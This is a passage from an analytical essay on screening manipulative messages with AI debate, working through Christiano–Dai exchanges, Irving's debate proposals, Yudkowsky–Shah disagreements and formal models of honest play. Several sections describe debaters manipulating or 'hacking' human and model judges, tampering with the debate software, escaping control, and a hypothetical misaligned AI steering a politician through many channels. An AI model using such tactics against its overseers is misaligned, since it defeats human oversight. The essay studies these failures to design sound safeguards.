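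The debate can still be useful. The debaters could agree that the claim is unsettled, and the software could then deliver the friend's letter with the strongest known objection attached. Ruth would then know that she was reading one side of an open question. But this protects her only if somebody has already thought of the objection or a debater can invent it in time.

Dai also worried about how the filter would affect everyone's thinking. Dai guessed that Christiano's AI could model what an uncompromised Wei Dai would naturally say, and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had manipulated Dai. But people also change their minds for good reasons, so the model would have to predict those changes too. If Dai came to an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it, Dai's own AI might warn that mentioning it would increase the risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend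 more on "what AI filters expect and let pass" than on what people actually thought. An early error could also become permanent, because the filter might mistake anyone who proposed a better model for an attacker trying to corrupt the existing one.

Such a model would also be hard to check. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and being changed by them in ways that affect how one proposes and evaluates later ones. Dai thinks machine learning might manage the evaluation, but there are too few examples of new ideas for it to learn to propose them, and the changes inside a thinker's head can't be observed. A commenter suggested building several models and testing whether they consistently agreed with each other and with people whose reasoning had been left out of the training data. Dai replied that the models could all fail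 on kinds of problems nobody had thought to test.

Christiano said that he would have the AI look directly at the effects of what was said and at what was wrong with it, rather than model the speaker. This matters for screening because a debater who must point to a flaw in the letter can't win merely by showing that its writer has changed her mind. But he accepted that his approach would end up looking much like Dai's in the kind of case Dai was describing.

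Christiano also decided that he and Dai had been talking about different attacks. He had been thinking of attacks on people going about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of attacks on people trying to answer hard questions together, when some of them may be saboteurs and none can find the answer alone. For Dai's situation, Christiano suggested telling one's AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and leaving the deepest moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development is over. He worried that people would instead keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. He was less worried, though still unsure, about whether communities could trust each other again afterwards.

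These replies narrow the original claim considerably. It still covers dishonest offers, threats and false alarms, but much less of moral and political argument, where a reader can't wait for the dangerous period to end before deciding how to vote. Dai and Christiano also disagree about how much is at stake. In the comments on *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to mistakes that are harder to avoid.

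### Picking the most useful of several honest letters

Christiano then worked through a version of Dai's attack in which every message is something a sincere person might have written. Each time, the attacker drafts a few natural messages and sends the one that most favours its conclusion. If it had picked drafts at random, the reader would have reached a position she endorsed. Because it always picks the most favourable one, the small errors add up.

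Suppose Ruth's friend wants her to leave her money to his foundation. For each letter, his AI assistant writes three drafts, each with a 50 per cent chance of favouring the foundation, and sends a favourable one if there is one. All three drafts are unfavourable one time in eight, so 87.5 per cent of the letters she receives will favour the foundation, compared with 50 per cent from an honest correspondent. The table shows how strongly her AI should suspect a correspondent of selecting letters this way if it starts from a prior probability of one in 1,000.

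| Letters so far | Letters favouring the foundation | Probability that he is selecting them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 4% |
| 20 | 18 | 60% |
| 40 | 35 | 99.7% |

A single letter is almost no evidence of a pattern, and by the time the pattern is clear, Ruth has read 20 or more. Christiano argues that the defender can at least treat the next favourable letter as especially harmful, because it adds to errors that already run in one direction.

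Even this depends on knowing that half of an honest friend's letters would favour the foundation. If the foundation is excellent, 87.5 per cent of honest letters might favour it too. Then the honest and the selected letters would show the same pattern, and 40 of them would be no more informative than one. The defender can tell which of two letters is more favourable, but it never sees the discarded drafts, so it can't tell whether the letters favour the foundation more than the truth does. Christiano acknowledged this problem, but thought it could arise only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the reader and her AI don't, or when she wants to defer to a discussion that includes other people. Ruth's AI could write sample letters to see how often they favoured the foundation, but they would leave out whatever her friend knows about it.

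A debate over one message can catch a false statement, a threat or a missing fact, because a debater can point to it, but it can't catch a sender who manipulates by selecting which draft to send. The accuser could say only that the sender might have thrown away other drafts, which is true of anyone who revises a letter. A judge who accepted that argument would have to block nearly everything. The letter might also be harmless by itself, since the manipulation lies in the series it belongs to.

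Giving the debaters the whole correspondence would let them argue about the pattern, but an attacker could spread its letters across several senders. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The politician hears the accusation from the AI, a chief of staff, a think tank and constituents, without realising that the AI is behind all of them. When asked for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. Debaters who saw only the think tank's report would miss most of this. They could look for a common origin, but they would need evidence of a link and not just agreement, because several people independently reaching the same view is normally a good reason to take it seriously.

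### When the attacker knows more

The mathematical result fails as soon as the attacker knows something that the defender doesn't. Suppose Larkfield has learned that Ruth's grandparents lost their orchard, and fills its email with pictures of apple trees. Her AI doesn't know about the orchard, so it assumes that the email won't affect her judgment and uses the first row of the earlier table instead of the second. It therefore lets the email through, and when she decides to invest, it raises its estimate to 63 per cent. Larkfield can predict that the AI's estimate will rise from 30 per cent to about 59 on average (0.915 × 63 + 0.085 × 10).

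A more capable attacker could do the same without any private facts, by predicting a reaction that the defender can't. A second debater would help only if it noticed something the first had missed, which is less likely if both are copies of one model with the same description of Ruth.

How much an attacker gains from personal information is uncertain. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* reviews one study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which personalised messages worked better than generic ones. In a third, tailoring political messages to their readers added little. The defender may also know the reader better than a stranger does, if she shares her history with it.

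But an attacker can choose its reader as well as its message. The same review cites work showing that AI models trained to win people's approval learn to target the users who are easiest to manipulate. An AI that guards only Ruth can't see that Larkfield chose her over 10,000 other people who seemed less promising. Its predictions about readers may also be less accurate for other subjects and countries. Akbulut and colleagues found that AI manipulation worked differently across both, so a defender tested on British investors might misjudge Indian patients.

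Some direct evidence suggests that subtlety favours the attacker. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasive texts by people and by AI in six European languages. Openly persuasive AI writing could be easier for automatic detectors to spot than human writing, but the detectors consistently did worse when the AI was subtle. They were tested on persuasion of any kind, with no opponent to challenge their verdicts. A debate might do better, but its judge would also have to decide whether the persuasion was manipulative.

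Christiano did not expect filters to be enough by themselves, and called them a minority of the story. An attacker can look for one weak point, while the defender has to guard them all. But attackers usually can't force anyone to read a message, and people could refuse messages from strangers who hadn't accepted legal liability or paid a deposit. Suppose Larkfield makes £2 on average from each misleading email, and loses a £50 deposit whenever someone later shows that one was manipulative. A 5 per cent chance of being found out would cost it £2.50 per email on average, so it would lose money even if every email got past the filters. That would deter a company trying to make a profit, but a government that wanted to influence one official might be willing to lose £50.

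## Keeping the debate from manipulating the judge

Christiano argues that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If so, a debater skilled enough to protect Ruth may also be skilled enough to manipulate the judge. The judge reads what the debaters write about Larkfield's email, though never the email itself, and each debater is trying to win the judge over.

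The debaters' statements could themselves be screened by a second debate, in which two more AIs argue over whether the judge can safely read them. That debate also needs a judge, who has to read what the new pair writes and so needs the same protection. Extra layers help only if each judge reads something less dangerous than the last one did. If a debate about a 600-word email takes 200 words, and a debate about those 200 words takes 50, the process might end with a text too short and plain to hide manipulation.

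### The right of reply

Manipulation is harder for a debater than for the sender of an email, because an equally capable opponent reads every word and gains by exposing a trick. Suppose the first debater tells the judge that Ruth has waited all her life for a chance like this and that it would be cruel to take it away. The second debater can answer that this is an appeal to guilt and has nothing to do with the email.

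Irving and colleagues accept that a sufficiently strong AI might talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone, which they call a mind hack. But they think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, and that if a hack takes many statements, the opposing debater can win by pointing it out partway through.

Suppose a hack takes five statements, and the opponent has an even chance of recognising each one as part of a hack. The opponent will spot the hack before the fifth statement about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the hack takes only one statement, the opponent cannot intervene before the judge has read it. The 94 per cent figure is optimistic, because the early steps of a long manipulation may look innocent.

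This can happen without the judge falling into a trance. The first speaker might open by saying, "My opponent will accuse me of manipulating you, because it has no answer on the facts." If the judge believes that, every later warning will seem to confirm it. Exposing a trick may not be enough either. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if its opponent refutes any one of its arguments, but they expect some judges to keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a different point was misleading.

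An honest debater might also manipulate the judge if that helped it win. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's biases. This would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

Irving and colleagues also suggest that an operator could notice a debater learning to hack the judge, because it might start winning every time it spoke first. But this wouldn't catch an AI whose first successful hack freed it from control. They would like debaters to stay honest throughout training, and would also like debate to be able to correct a sudden large lapse, since a single lapse could undo safety that depends only on the debaters staying honest.

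### Limits on what the judge sees

The operator can also restrict what reaches the judge, though every restriction removes something an honest debater might need.

Short statements make it harder to overwhelm the judge or build up a mood. The AI that out-argued champion debaters lost its lead when researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The case against Larkfield's email would fit a strict limit of 22 words: "The email says Ruth can ask for her money back at any time. Clause 14 lets the company refuse for five years." An argument that rests on a dozen small signs would not fit. The debaters could spread it over many turns, but in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that when current models reason back and forth, their accuracy collapses after a few turns.

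A third model could paraphrase each statement in plain prose before the judge sees it. This would remove flattery, rhythm and any odd wording that happened to sway the judge, but not threats or false claims. It would also lose the exact wording, which may be what the debaters are disputing. If the paraphrase said that Ruth could *get* her money back at any time, instead of *ask for* it, the second speaker would seem to be accusing the company of an outright lie, and the first speaker could truthfully deny it. Both debaters would therefore need a chance to correct the paraphrase. The judge would also be trusting a third AI, which the original statement might manipulate.

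Showing only small fragments of the message shields the judge from most of the sender's writing, but it may also hide evidence the judge needs, as the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests. When the pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were scattered across the digits. When a liar chose some of the pixels, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. This is probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

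A message that manipulates by leaving something out creates the same difficulty, because a debater can't quote an omission. To show that Larkfield mentions the five-year limit only on page 31, the second speaker would need the software to search the whole text and report the result. And if a sender has put all the manipulation in one sentence, a debater may quote that sentence to the judge.

The debaters could avoid quoting the message and argue about its predicted effects instead. The second speaker might say that most people in Ruth's position would invest after reading the email, and that most of those who invested would regret it once they understood clause 14. The judge would see none of Larkfield's words, but would have no way to check the prediction.

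A game that Irving and colleagues tried informally suggests a compromise. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is, before a judge who can't see it. They can say whatever they like, but each can reveal only one pixel during the debate. If one of them lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a player who doesn't challenge a claim in effect concedes it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play.

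In a screening debate, each side could similarly argue in its own words and keep one short quotation in reserve. The threat of quotation would discourage lies about what the email contains, but not lies about what Ruth would later regret, because the email can't settle that.

The software could withhold the debate from the judge until it is over, then show each statement beside its reply, so that no statement can win the judge over before the opponent answers. The debaters would still take turns, which preserves the advantage of being able to respond to the other player. Having them write simultaneously would weaken that advantage. In the digit experiment, the judge saw all the pixels together at the end, so the benefit of moving second came from responding to the other player, not from the order in which the judge saw the pixels. In a version with six pixels, where the liar could change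 its story during the game, the honest player won 81.5 per cent of games when it moved second and 67.4 per cent when it moved first.

The delay has drawbacks too. The judge can't ask a question partway through, and the operator can't ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. Irving and colleagues would use those opinions to test whether a debate is settling, which it isn't if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. The delay also wouldn't help against a statement so powerful that the judge ignores the reply printed next to it.

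### A model in place of the human judge

If an AI model judges the debate, no person has to read it. Irving and colleagues proposed this mainly to save time. They would train a model to predict human verdicts, let it judge most of the debates, and check it by showing some of the same debates to people. The model wouldn't need to be as capable as the debaters if judging is easier than debating, as Irving and colleagues assume.

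More importantly for screening, a model judge can do less damage than a human if a debater manipulates it. A manipulated human judge might release the email, phone Ruth to recommend it, and trust the same debater next time. The operator can restrict a model to answering "safe" or "manipulative" and reset it after every debate, so a successful manipulation causes only one false verdict.

But a model can be misled in ways that would not work on a person. The judge that mistook 5s for 8s was a model, and debaters that train against a language model may find some phrase or layout that wins its approval for no good reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving compared this to the board game Go, where a program that trains only against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong one. Debaters that train long enough against a fixed judge would likewise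 learn to exploit its mistakes to win approval, and would become bad at whatever it was supposed to reward.

Updating the judge regularly would help, but that requires new human verdicts, so people still have to read some debates. The most useful debates to check are those in which the judge model might have been manipulated, and these are also the riskiest for a person to read. The operator could give human checkers a paraphrase, but they might then miss the phrase that manipulated the model.

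A debater might also attack the software instead of the judge. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that changes the program so that both sides win forever. They say the opponent could win by exposing the plan, but would have no reason to complain once the change was made.

### Errors that judges share

Judges also make mistakes when nobody has manipulated them. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. A judge who is sure that established companies don't mislead their customers will start on Larkfield's side. The second speaker's rebuttal may then fail because it depends on something that both debaters know but the judge doesn't accept.

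The judge may also be unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow the dispute to a single step. A judge who doesn't know what the terms mean might still be able to tell whether the step follows from premises that both sides accept. But they expect this example to make readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. Similarly, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time might find every part of a 100-statement debate reasonable and still lose track of the whole.

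Other judgments depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces simply add up, but less well when they interact, as in Ruth's case, where the Friday deadline matters mainly because the terms are long and she has never bought shares.

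Proposed remedies include giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, and telling them to focus on what they know instead of what they believe. Some of the cited psychology studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, but another did not. Surprisingly, one found that strong negative emotions reduced it.

Another of their suggestions is to take a majority vote among several judges, but this corrects only the mistakes that judges don't share. Suppose judge *i* scores a debate as

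sᵢ = t + b + eᵢ,

where *t* is the score the debate deserves, *b* is a bias common to all the judges, and *eᵢ* is that judge's own random error. Averaging over many judges makes the random errors cancel, but leaves *t* + *b*. No number of judges will remove *b*, because every one of them adds it again.

A vote has the same limit. If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that a confident tone fools all nine in one debate out of five, and that in the other debates each judge is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding judges can't raise that above 80 per cent.

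Since training would reward that tone, it would soon appear in more than one debate in five. A model trained on the judges' verdicts would have the same problem. It could average out their random errors, but it would learn the errors they share as if they were correct.

In an online comment, Irving explains why better rules for debate may not be enough. He treats debate as a shortcut for a much larger process in which people follow every branch of the argument, not only the one the debaters choose. Debate is then safe only if that full process would reach safe answers, even with small disturbances, and if training produces debaters that imitate it. Systematic human bias can break the first condition however well the debaters are trained. If people who had heard every possible argument about Larkfield's email would still excuse the buried clause, a perfect debate would lead to the same verdict.

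Irving thinks that some forms of debate might withstand some kinds of systematic error, and calls this a big issue that needs more work. He worries about using AI to automate safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". People who use debate to screen messages might also be reluctant to hear that the screen doesn't work.

An operator could look for some shared errors by running the same debate twice, swapping the two sides' styles but not their arguments. If the verdicts followed the confident tone, the operator would have found a bias that a vote would have hidden. But this test only works for biases that somebody has thought of.

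### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI safety, doubts that human ratings can control a powerful AI. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses training an AI on a wide range of situations in which people say what the right behaviour would be. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, gives the example of an AI that answers emails and social media posts while users rate its replies. Yudkowsky asks whether this AI is too weak to "just hack the humans" who read its text. Shah agrees to assume for the moment that it is.

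Yudkowsky then argues that the ratings are reliable only while the AI is too weak to fool the people giving them, but the tasks he thinks could save the world need a far stronger AI. He expects its abilities to carry over to those tasks, but not its willingness to accept correction. He also points out that people can't train an AI by labelling its dangerous outputs as bad if the first such output kills them. These arguments are about ratings in general, but a judge's verdict is also a rating. A statement that manipulated the judge would be a milder version of the same problem, because the judge would reward it instead of marking it as bad.

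Shah replies that there is no particular reason to expect the training to carry over safely, but no strong reason to expect it to fail either. A robot that learned to drive using only blue cars wouldn't necessarily drive red ones badly. Shah also thinks many measures that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes catastrophic.

Yudkowsky and Shah also disagree about warning signs. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who see their AI openly trying to manipulate people and understand what this means, but who can suppress the behaviour without being able to fix its cause, while other developers catch up. Shah suggests having AI assistants search for inputs that make a system misbehave, then training the system on them. In a screening debate, such assistants could search for statements that reliably swing a model judge. Yudkowsky regards such methods as tricks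 that were always part of the plan, and he doesn't expect them to be enough.

Shah's point about partial measures is stronger for screening than for the tasks Yudkowsky has in mind, because Ruth's screen doesn't have to save the world. It is useful if it works against the senders who write to her now, even if a superintelligent AI could defeat it. But as those senders get better AI, her debaters must improve too, and at some point a single statement from a debater might be enough to manipulate the judge. Nobody knows how capable a debater would have to be for that.

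In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening position that making superintelligent AI safe is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". The two had agreed to raise a hand to show how much they disagreed, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving, however, told 80,000 Hours that none of the techniques now used for scalable oversight definitely works at scale, and that he expects some kind of shift as AI passes human ability. He hopes that an AI that starts out close enough to good behaviour will help supervise its own training and stay close, but he doesn't know whether it will.

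Irving is also less confident than many researchers at AI companies that good behaviour will carry over to new tasks. At Google DeepMind, he worked on a chatbot called Sparrow that had learned to avoid racist statements, mostly while answering factual questions. When the team trained it to write poetry, it still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions but would write horribly racist poems. Similarly, debaters that had learned to be honest with the judge about investment offers might be less honest about a love letter or a political appeal, so an operator would have to test them on each kind of message.

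## Why the first speaker may do best by telling the truth

A judge who is biased, or who can follow only part of an argument, will often pick the wrong winner. A debate can still make its first speaker honest if a true claim is more likely to win than a false one, even if the judge isn't right most of the time.

### Comparing a true claim with a false one

The first speaker can call Larkfield's email safe or manipulative. Write w(c | t) for its chance of winning with claim c when the truth is t and the second speaker replies as well as possible. Telling the truth pays if

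w(safe | safe) > w(manipulative | safe), and

w(manipulative | manipulative) > w(safe | manipulative).

Each line compares two claims about the same email, because the speaker can choose what to say about the email but can't change it. When both lines hold, telling the truth is the first speaker's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the payoffs are chances of winning instead of the points used earlier. The figures in this table are invented.

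| | Email is safe | Email is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **First speaker says "safe"** | wins 45% | wins 15% |
| **First speaker says "manipulative"** | wins 20% | wins 40% |

In this case, an honest first speaker loses most of its debates, perhaps because the second speaker is good at casting doubt. It would lose even more by lying, so it tells the truth. A first speaker that knew the truth would therefore be right about every email, even though the judge would reject 55 or 60 per cent of its claims. The software should then act on the first speaker's claim and ignore the judge's verdict, which serves only to give the speaker a reason to be honest.

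Suppose the judge trusts alarms, so that a false alarm wins 60 per cent of the time and a true "safe" only 50. The first speaker will then call every harmless email manipulative. If a true alarm also wins more often than a false "safe", it will call every email manipulative, and Ruth will learn nothing from its claim. An operator would notice this quickly and could correct it by changing the rewards. If winning with an alarm earned 0.8 of a point instead of 1, a false alarm would be worth 0.48 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 for a true "safe".

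The operator could also change how the judge picks a winner, which *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats as the central problem. It starts from the idea that the side in the right generally has more and better arguments. In one example, a politician sets up a game that reveals roughly how many supporting examples each of two economists could have given. A judge in a screening debate might similarly ask the accuser for a second, unrelated fault in the email, which should be harder to find in a harmless email than in a manipulative one.

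The argument so far assumes that the second speaker always gives the best reply. Suppose instead that it overlooks clause 14 half the time and accepts a false "safe". The first speaker then wins 57.5 per cent of the time by lying (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15), compared with 40 per cent for a true alarm. With these figures, lying is the better strategy once the second speaker misses more than about 29 per cent of such lies.

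A dominant strategy would remove this dependence on the opponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a form of debate in which honest play is dominant for both debaters, though a human judge must still recognise a flawed claim once a debater has singled it out. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, which matters for screening because earlier guarantees were looser. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate design as successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. When one email in 1,000 is manipulative, a speaker that calls every email safe is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every manipulative one.

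### When the first speaker isn't sure

A real speaker would rarely be certain. Let p be the probability it gives to the email being manipulative. With the figures in the table, its chance of winning is 0.40p + 0.20(1 − p) if it says "manipulative" and 0.15p + 0.45(1 − p) if it says "safe". Saying "manipulative" gives the better chance only when p is above 50 per cent.

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, however, Ruth's software should withhold an email once p passes about 1 per cent. A speaker that gives an email a 40 per cent chance of being manipulative will say "safe", its honest best guess. On the earlier figures for investment appeals, delivering that email would cost Ruth £800 on average (0.4 × £2,000), while withholding it would cost her £12 (0.6 × £20).

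The threshold depends on how much the speaker gains from the truth in each case:

threshold = S ÷ (S + M),

where S is the advantage of a true claim over a false one when the email is safe, and M is the same advantage when it is manipulative. Both are 0.25 in the table. For a threshold of 1 per cent, M would have to be about 100 times S.

One way to make honesty the first speaker's best strategy is to penalize some losses more heavily. Suppose the first speaker gains one point for winning and loses one for losing, or more than one if it loses after answering "safe". The second speaker gains whatever the first loses, so the game stays zero-sum.

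| Cost of losing with "safe" | First speaker says "manipulative" when p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 1.8 | 5% |
| 1.886 | 1% |
| 1.91 | 0% (it flags everything) |

This works in theory but would be hard to use, because the penalty that gives the right threshold is almost the same as the one that makes the speaker flag everything. If a true "safe" won 44 per cent of the time instead of 45, a penalty of 1.886 would be too high. No operator will know a judge's behaviour that precisely, and that behaviour would change as the debaters learned.

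For planted messages, the operator knows the truth and doesn't need the judge's verdict. It can deduct 100 points for a false "safe" and one for a false alarm, so the first speaker does best by flagging any message it thinks has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being manipulative, however the judge behaves. But this is ordinary training on labelled examples, and debate is meant for messages nobody can label.

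An easier remedy is to change the mix of training messages. Suppose one training message in 11 is manipulative, and a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of manipulation by ten. In training, that evidence raises the odds from 1:10 to 1:1, which is the speaker's 50 per cent threshold. In Ruth's inbox, it raises them from 1:999 to about 1:100, which is her 1 per cent threshold. So a speaker that responds to evidence in her inbox as it did in training will flag emails at about the right point. If it adjusts for manipulation being rarer there, it will go back to flagging emails only at the 50 per cent threshold.

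Training on a larger share of manipulative messages also gives the speaker a stronger reason to learn to recognize them. If only one training message in 1,000 were manipulative, calling every message safe would lower the speaker's win rate by 0.025 percentage points.

### Asking for a probability

The mismatch arises because the speaker has only two words to choose from. It could report a probability, q, that the email is manipulative, and leave the software to apply Ruth's threshold. The operator would then need a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a speaker expects its best score when it reports what it really believes. The quadratic rule, for example, charges (q − y)², where y is 1 if the email is manipulative and 0 if it isn't. A speaker that believes p expects to pay

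p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. The squaring is essential. If the charge were simply the distance between q and y, the speaker would do best to report 0 whenever p was below 50 per cent, and Ruth would be back where she started.

The quadratic rule penalises misreporting only weakly at the small probabilities that matter most to her. A speaker that believes the probability is 2 per cent but reports 0.1 per cent expects to lose only 0.00036 of a point. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the speaker gave to the true answer. The same understatement then has an expected loss of about 0.04 of a point, over 100 times as much.

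Someone still has to supply y. If the operator doesn't know the truth, it has to use the judge's verdict, and the speaker will then report the probability that the judge calls the email manipulative. Suppose the judge does so for 80 per cent of manipulative emails and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A speaker that is certain an email is harmless will report 10 per cent. The operator can convert the report, q, into the probability of manipulation, p, with the formula p = (q − 0.1) ÷ 0.7. But if the judge's false alarm rate is really 11 per cent, the speaker will report 11 per cent for the same email. The formula turns that into 1.4 per cent, which is high enough for the software to withhold the email. Probability reports are still the best of these options, because one speaker can serve readers with different thresholds. When manipulation is rare, however, the operator must know the judge's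 error rates very accurately.

### When there is time for the truth to win

So far we have assumed the chances of winning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) examines what would make them favourable, using a simple model called feature debate. In this model, the answer to a question depends on a set of facts, called features, and both debaters know all of them. Each debater states an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge starts with accurate general expectations and updates them correctly on each feature, but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which features to reveal. Each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the distance between its opponent's answer and that belief.

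Debaters in this model can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. They can mislead only by choosing which features to reveal. For Larkfield's email, an answer of 1 could mean "manipulative", and the features would include the past returns, the Friday deadline and clause 14.

If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the other does. The judge will then reach the right answer, so both debaters do best to give it. With just one more relevant feature, however, the worst-case error can be as large as possible, and for some questions the average error is ½, the same as a debater would get by answering ½ every time.

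Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate fails when time is short, including questions that are harder to argue from one side than the other. Suppose an email is safe only if all ten of its sentences are honest, and the honest debater has time to show that five of them are. If the judge thinks each remaining sentence has a 50 per cent chance of being honest, its belief that the email is safe will reach only 3 per cent (0.5⁵). The opponent only has to talk about something else to keep it there. A judge who expects 99 per cent of sentences to be honest would end at 95 per cent on the same evidence, so the judge's starting expectations determine the outcome when the debate is too short.

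Other debates never settle. In the model, this happens when the answer depends on whether the number of features of some kind is odd or even, so each one revealed reverses the apparent answer. A debate about Ruth's email might go the same way. One debater says the company can refuse withdrawals, the other says it has waived that right, the first says the waiver has expired, and so on. A judge might feel confident after each statement and side with whoever spoke last.

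A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. It might point out, truthfully, that someone with the same name as Larkfield's director was once convicted of fraud. The honest debater must then use a turn to show that this was a different person. In the worst case, answering one such point takes several turns.

An operator could test for these failures by running a sample of debates in both orders and distrusting the kinds of message for which the order changes the judge's final belief. In feature debate, any such change benefits the debater who speaks last. Suppose the judge ends at 0.7 when the accuser speaks last and at 0.3 when the defender does. Kovařík and Carey show that the debate can then produce an answer at least half that gap, or 0.2, from the truth. A small gap wouldn't prove that the judge was right, since the judge could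 reach nearly the same false belief in both orders.

Speaking order makes no difference when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then presents its strongest points first, and the judge combines them. Suppose four signs of manipulation multiply the odds that a message is manipulative by 8, 4, 2 and 2, and two signs of honesty divide them by 4 and 2. Starting from even odds, all six signs give 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If each debater has time for only two, the judge gets 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. This is too low because the debate leaves out the two weaker signs of manipulation, but it still correctly favours manipulation.

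Feature debate suggests that screening should work well for emails like Larkfield's, where one checkable fact is enough to judge the email. It should work less well when the harm comes from the combined effect of many small details, unless the debate is long. The model leaves out lies, misunderstandings and manipulation of the judge, so a real debate could fail even when the debaters have time to present every relevant fact.

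### Adding facts and blurring them

A debater with little evidence of its own can try to make the opponent's evidence less clear. The economists Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) compare this with adding evidence in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*. In their model, an accuser and a respondent compete for the support of an audience that doesn't know the truth. Before the truth is known, the accuser commits to a strategy, and the respondent sees it and then commits to its own. The respondent can only add to what the accuser reveals in one version of the model, called sequential disclosure, and can only blur what the accuser reveals in the other, called sequential obfuscation.

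When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the audience learns the whole truth under disclosure and nothing under obfuscation. Under disclosure, either side can reveal everything by itself, and it would do so if the outcome were otherwise worse for it than full disclosure. Because any outcome that is better than full disclosure for one side is worse for the other, everything is revealed. The same reasoning applies under obfuscation, where either side can ensure that the audience learns nothing. Neither result depends on who moves first or on what the audience believed beforehand.

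A screening debate should let the second speaker add facts but make it hard for that speaker to blur the first speaker's point. Quoting clause 14 is disclosure, while calling the first speaker a known liar or burying its point under 20 irrelevant ones is obfuscation. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk worry about who would decide what counts as toxic in a public debate. The problem is smaller in a screening debate because the operator can write the rules into the software, with a word limit and an automatic check on each quotation. Some of the problem remains, because a remark like "that clause hardly ever matters" might be useful context or an attempt to blur.

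The disclosure result assumes that the audience knows both sides' strategies and draws the right conclusions from them, and that each side can reveal the whole truth. Revealing the whole truth may take too long, as feature debate shows. Fixing strategies in advance is more realistic for trained AI systems than for politicians, because training largely determines how a debater will argue before any particular email arrives.

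Predictions about what Ruth would regret can't be disclosed in this way, because no quotation can confirm them. Economists call statements that carry no direct penalty and prove nothing "cheap talk". *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models competitive debate as cheap talk and finds that, in the worst equilibrium, the judge does no better than if it ignored the debate. In that equilibrium, each debater says whatever would help it win, so its statements carry no information and the judge is right to disregard them.

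That result describes the worst equilibrium, and better ones may exist. Still, it suggests that debaters should tie their predictions about Ruth to something the judge can check. Instead of "She would regret it," which is cheap talk, a debater could offer evidence such as "Of 50 first-time investors who read these terms in full, 41 declined the offer," if such a test exists and the software can confirm the figures.

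### What the second speaker should do when the first is right

With the invented winning chances, the second speaker wins 55 per cent of the time when it challenges a true "safe" and 60 per cent when it challenges a true alarm. If conceding counts as a loss, the second speaker should therefore challenge everything. The first speaker would still be honest, but screening would take longer because the second speaker would never concede.

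In *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, described a further danger. If training succeeds, the first speaker will nearly always take the true answer, leaving the second to defend a false one. A judge who notices this will start to believe the first speaker and disregard objections. If the judge always sided with the first speaker, all four winning chances would be 1 and neither inequality would hold. The training's success would then have removed the first speaker's incentive to tell the truth.

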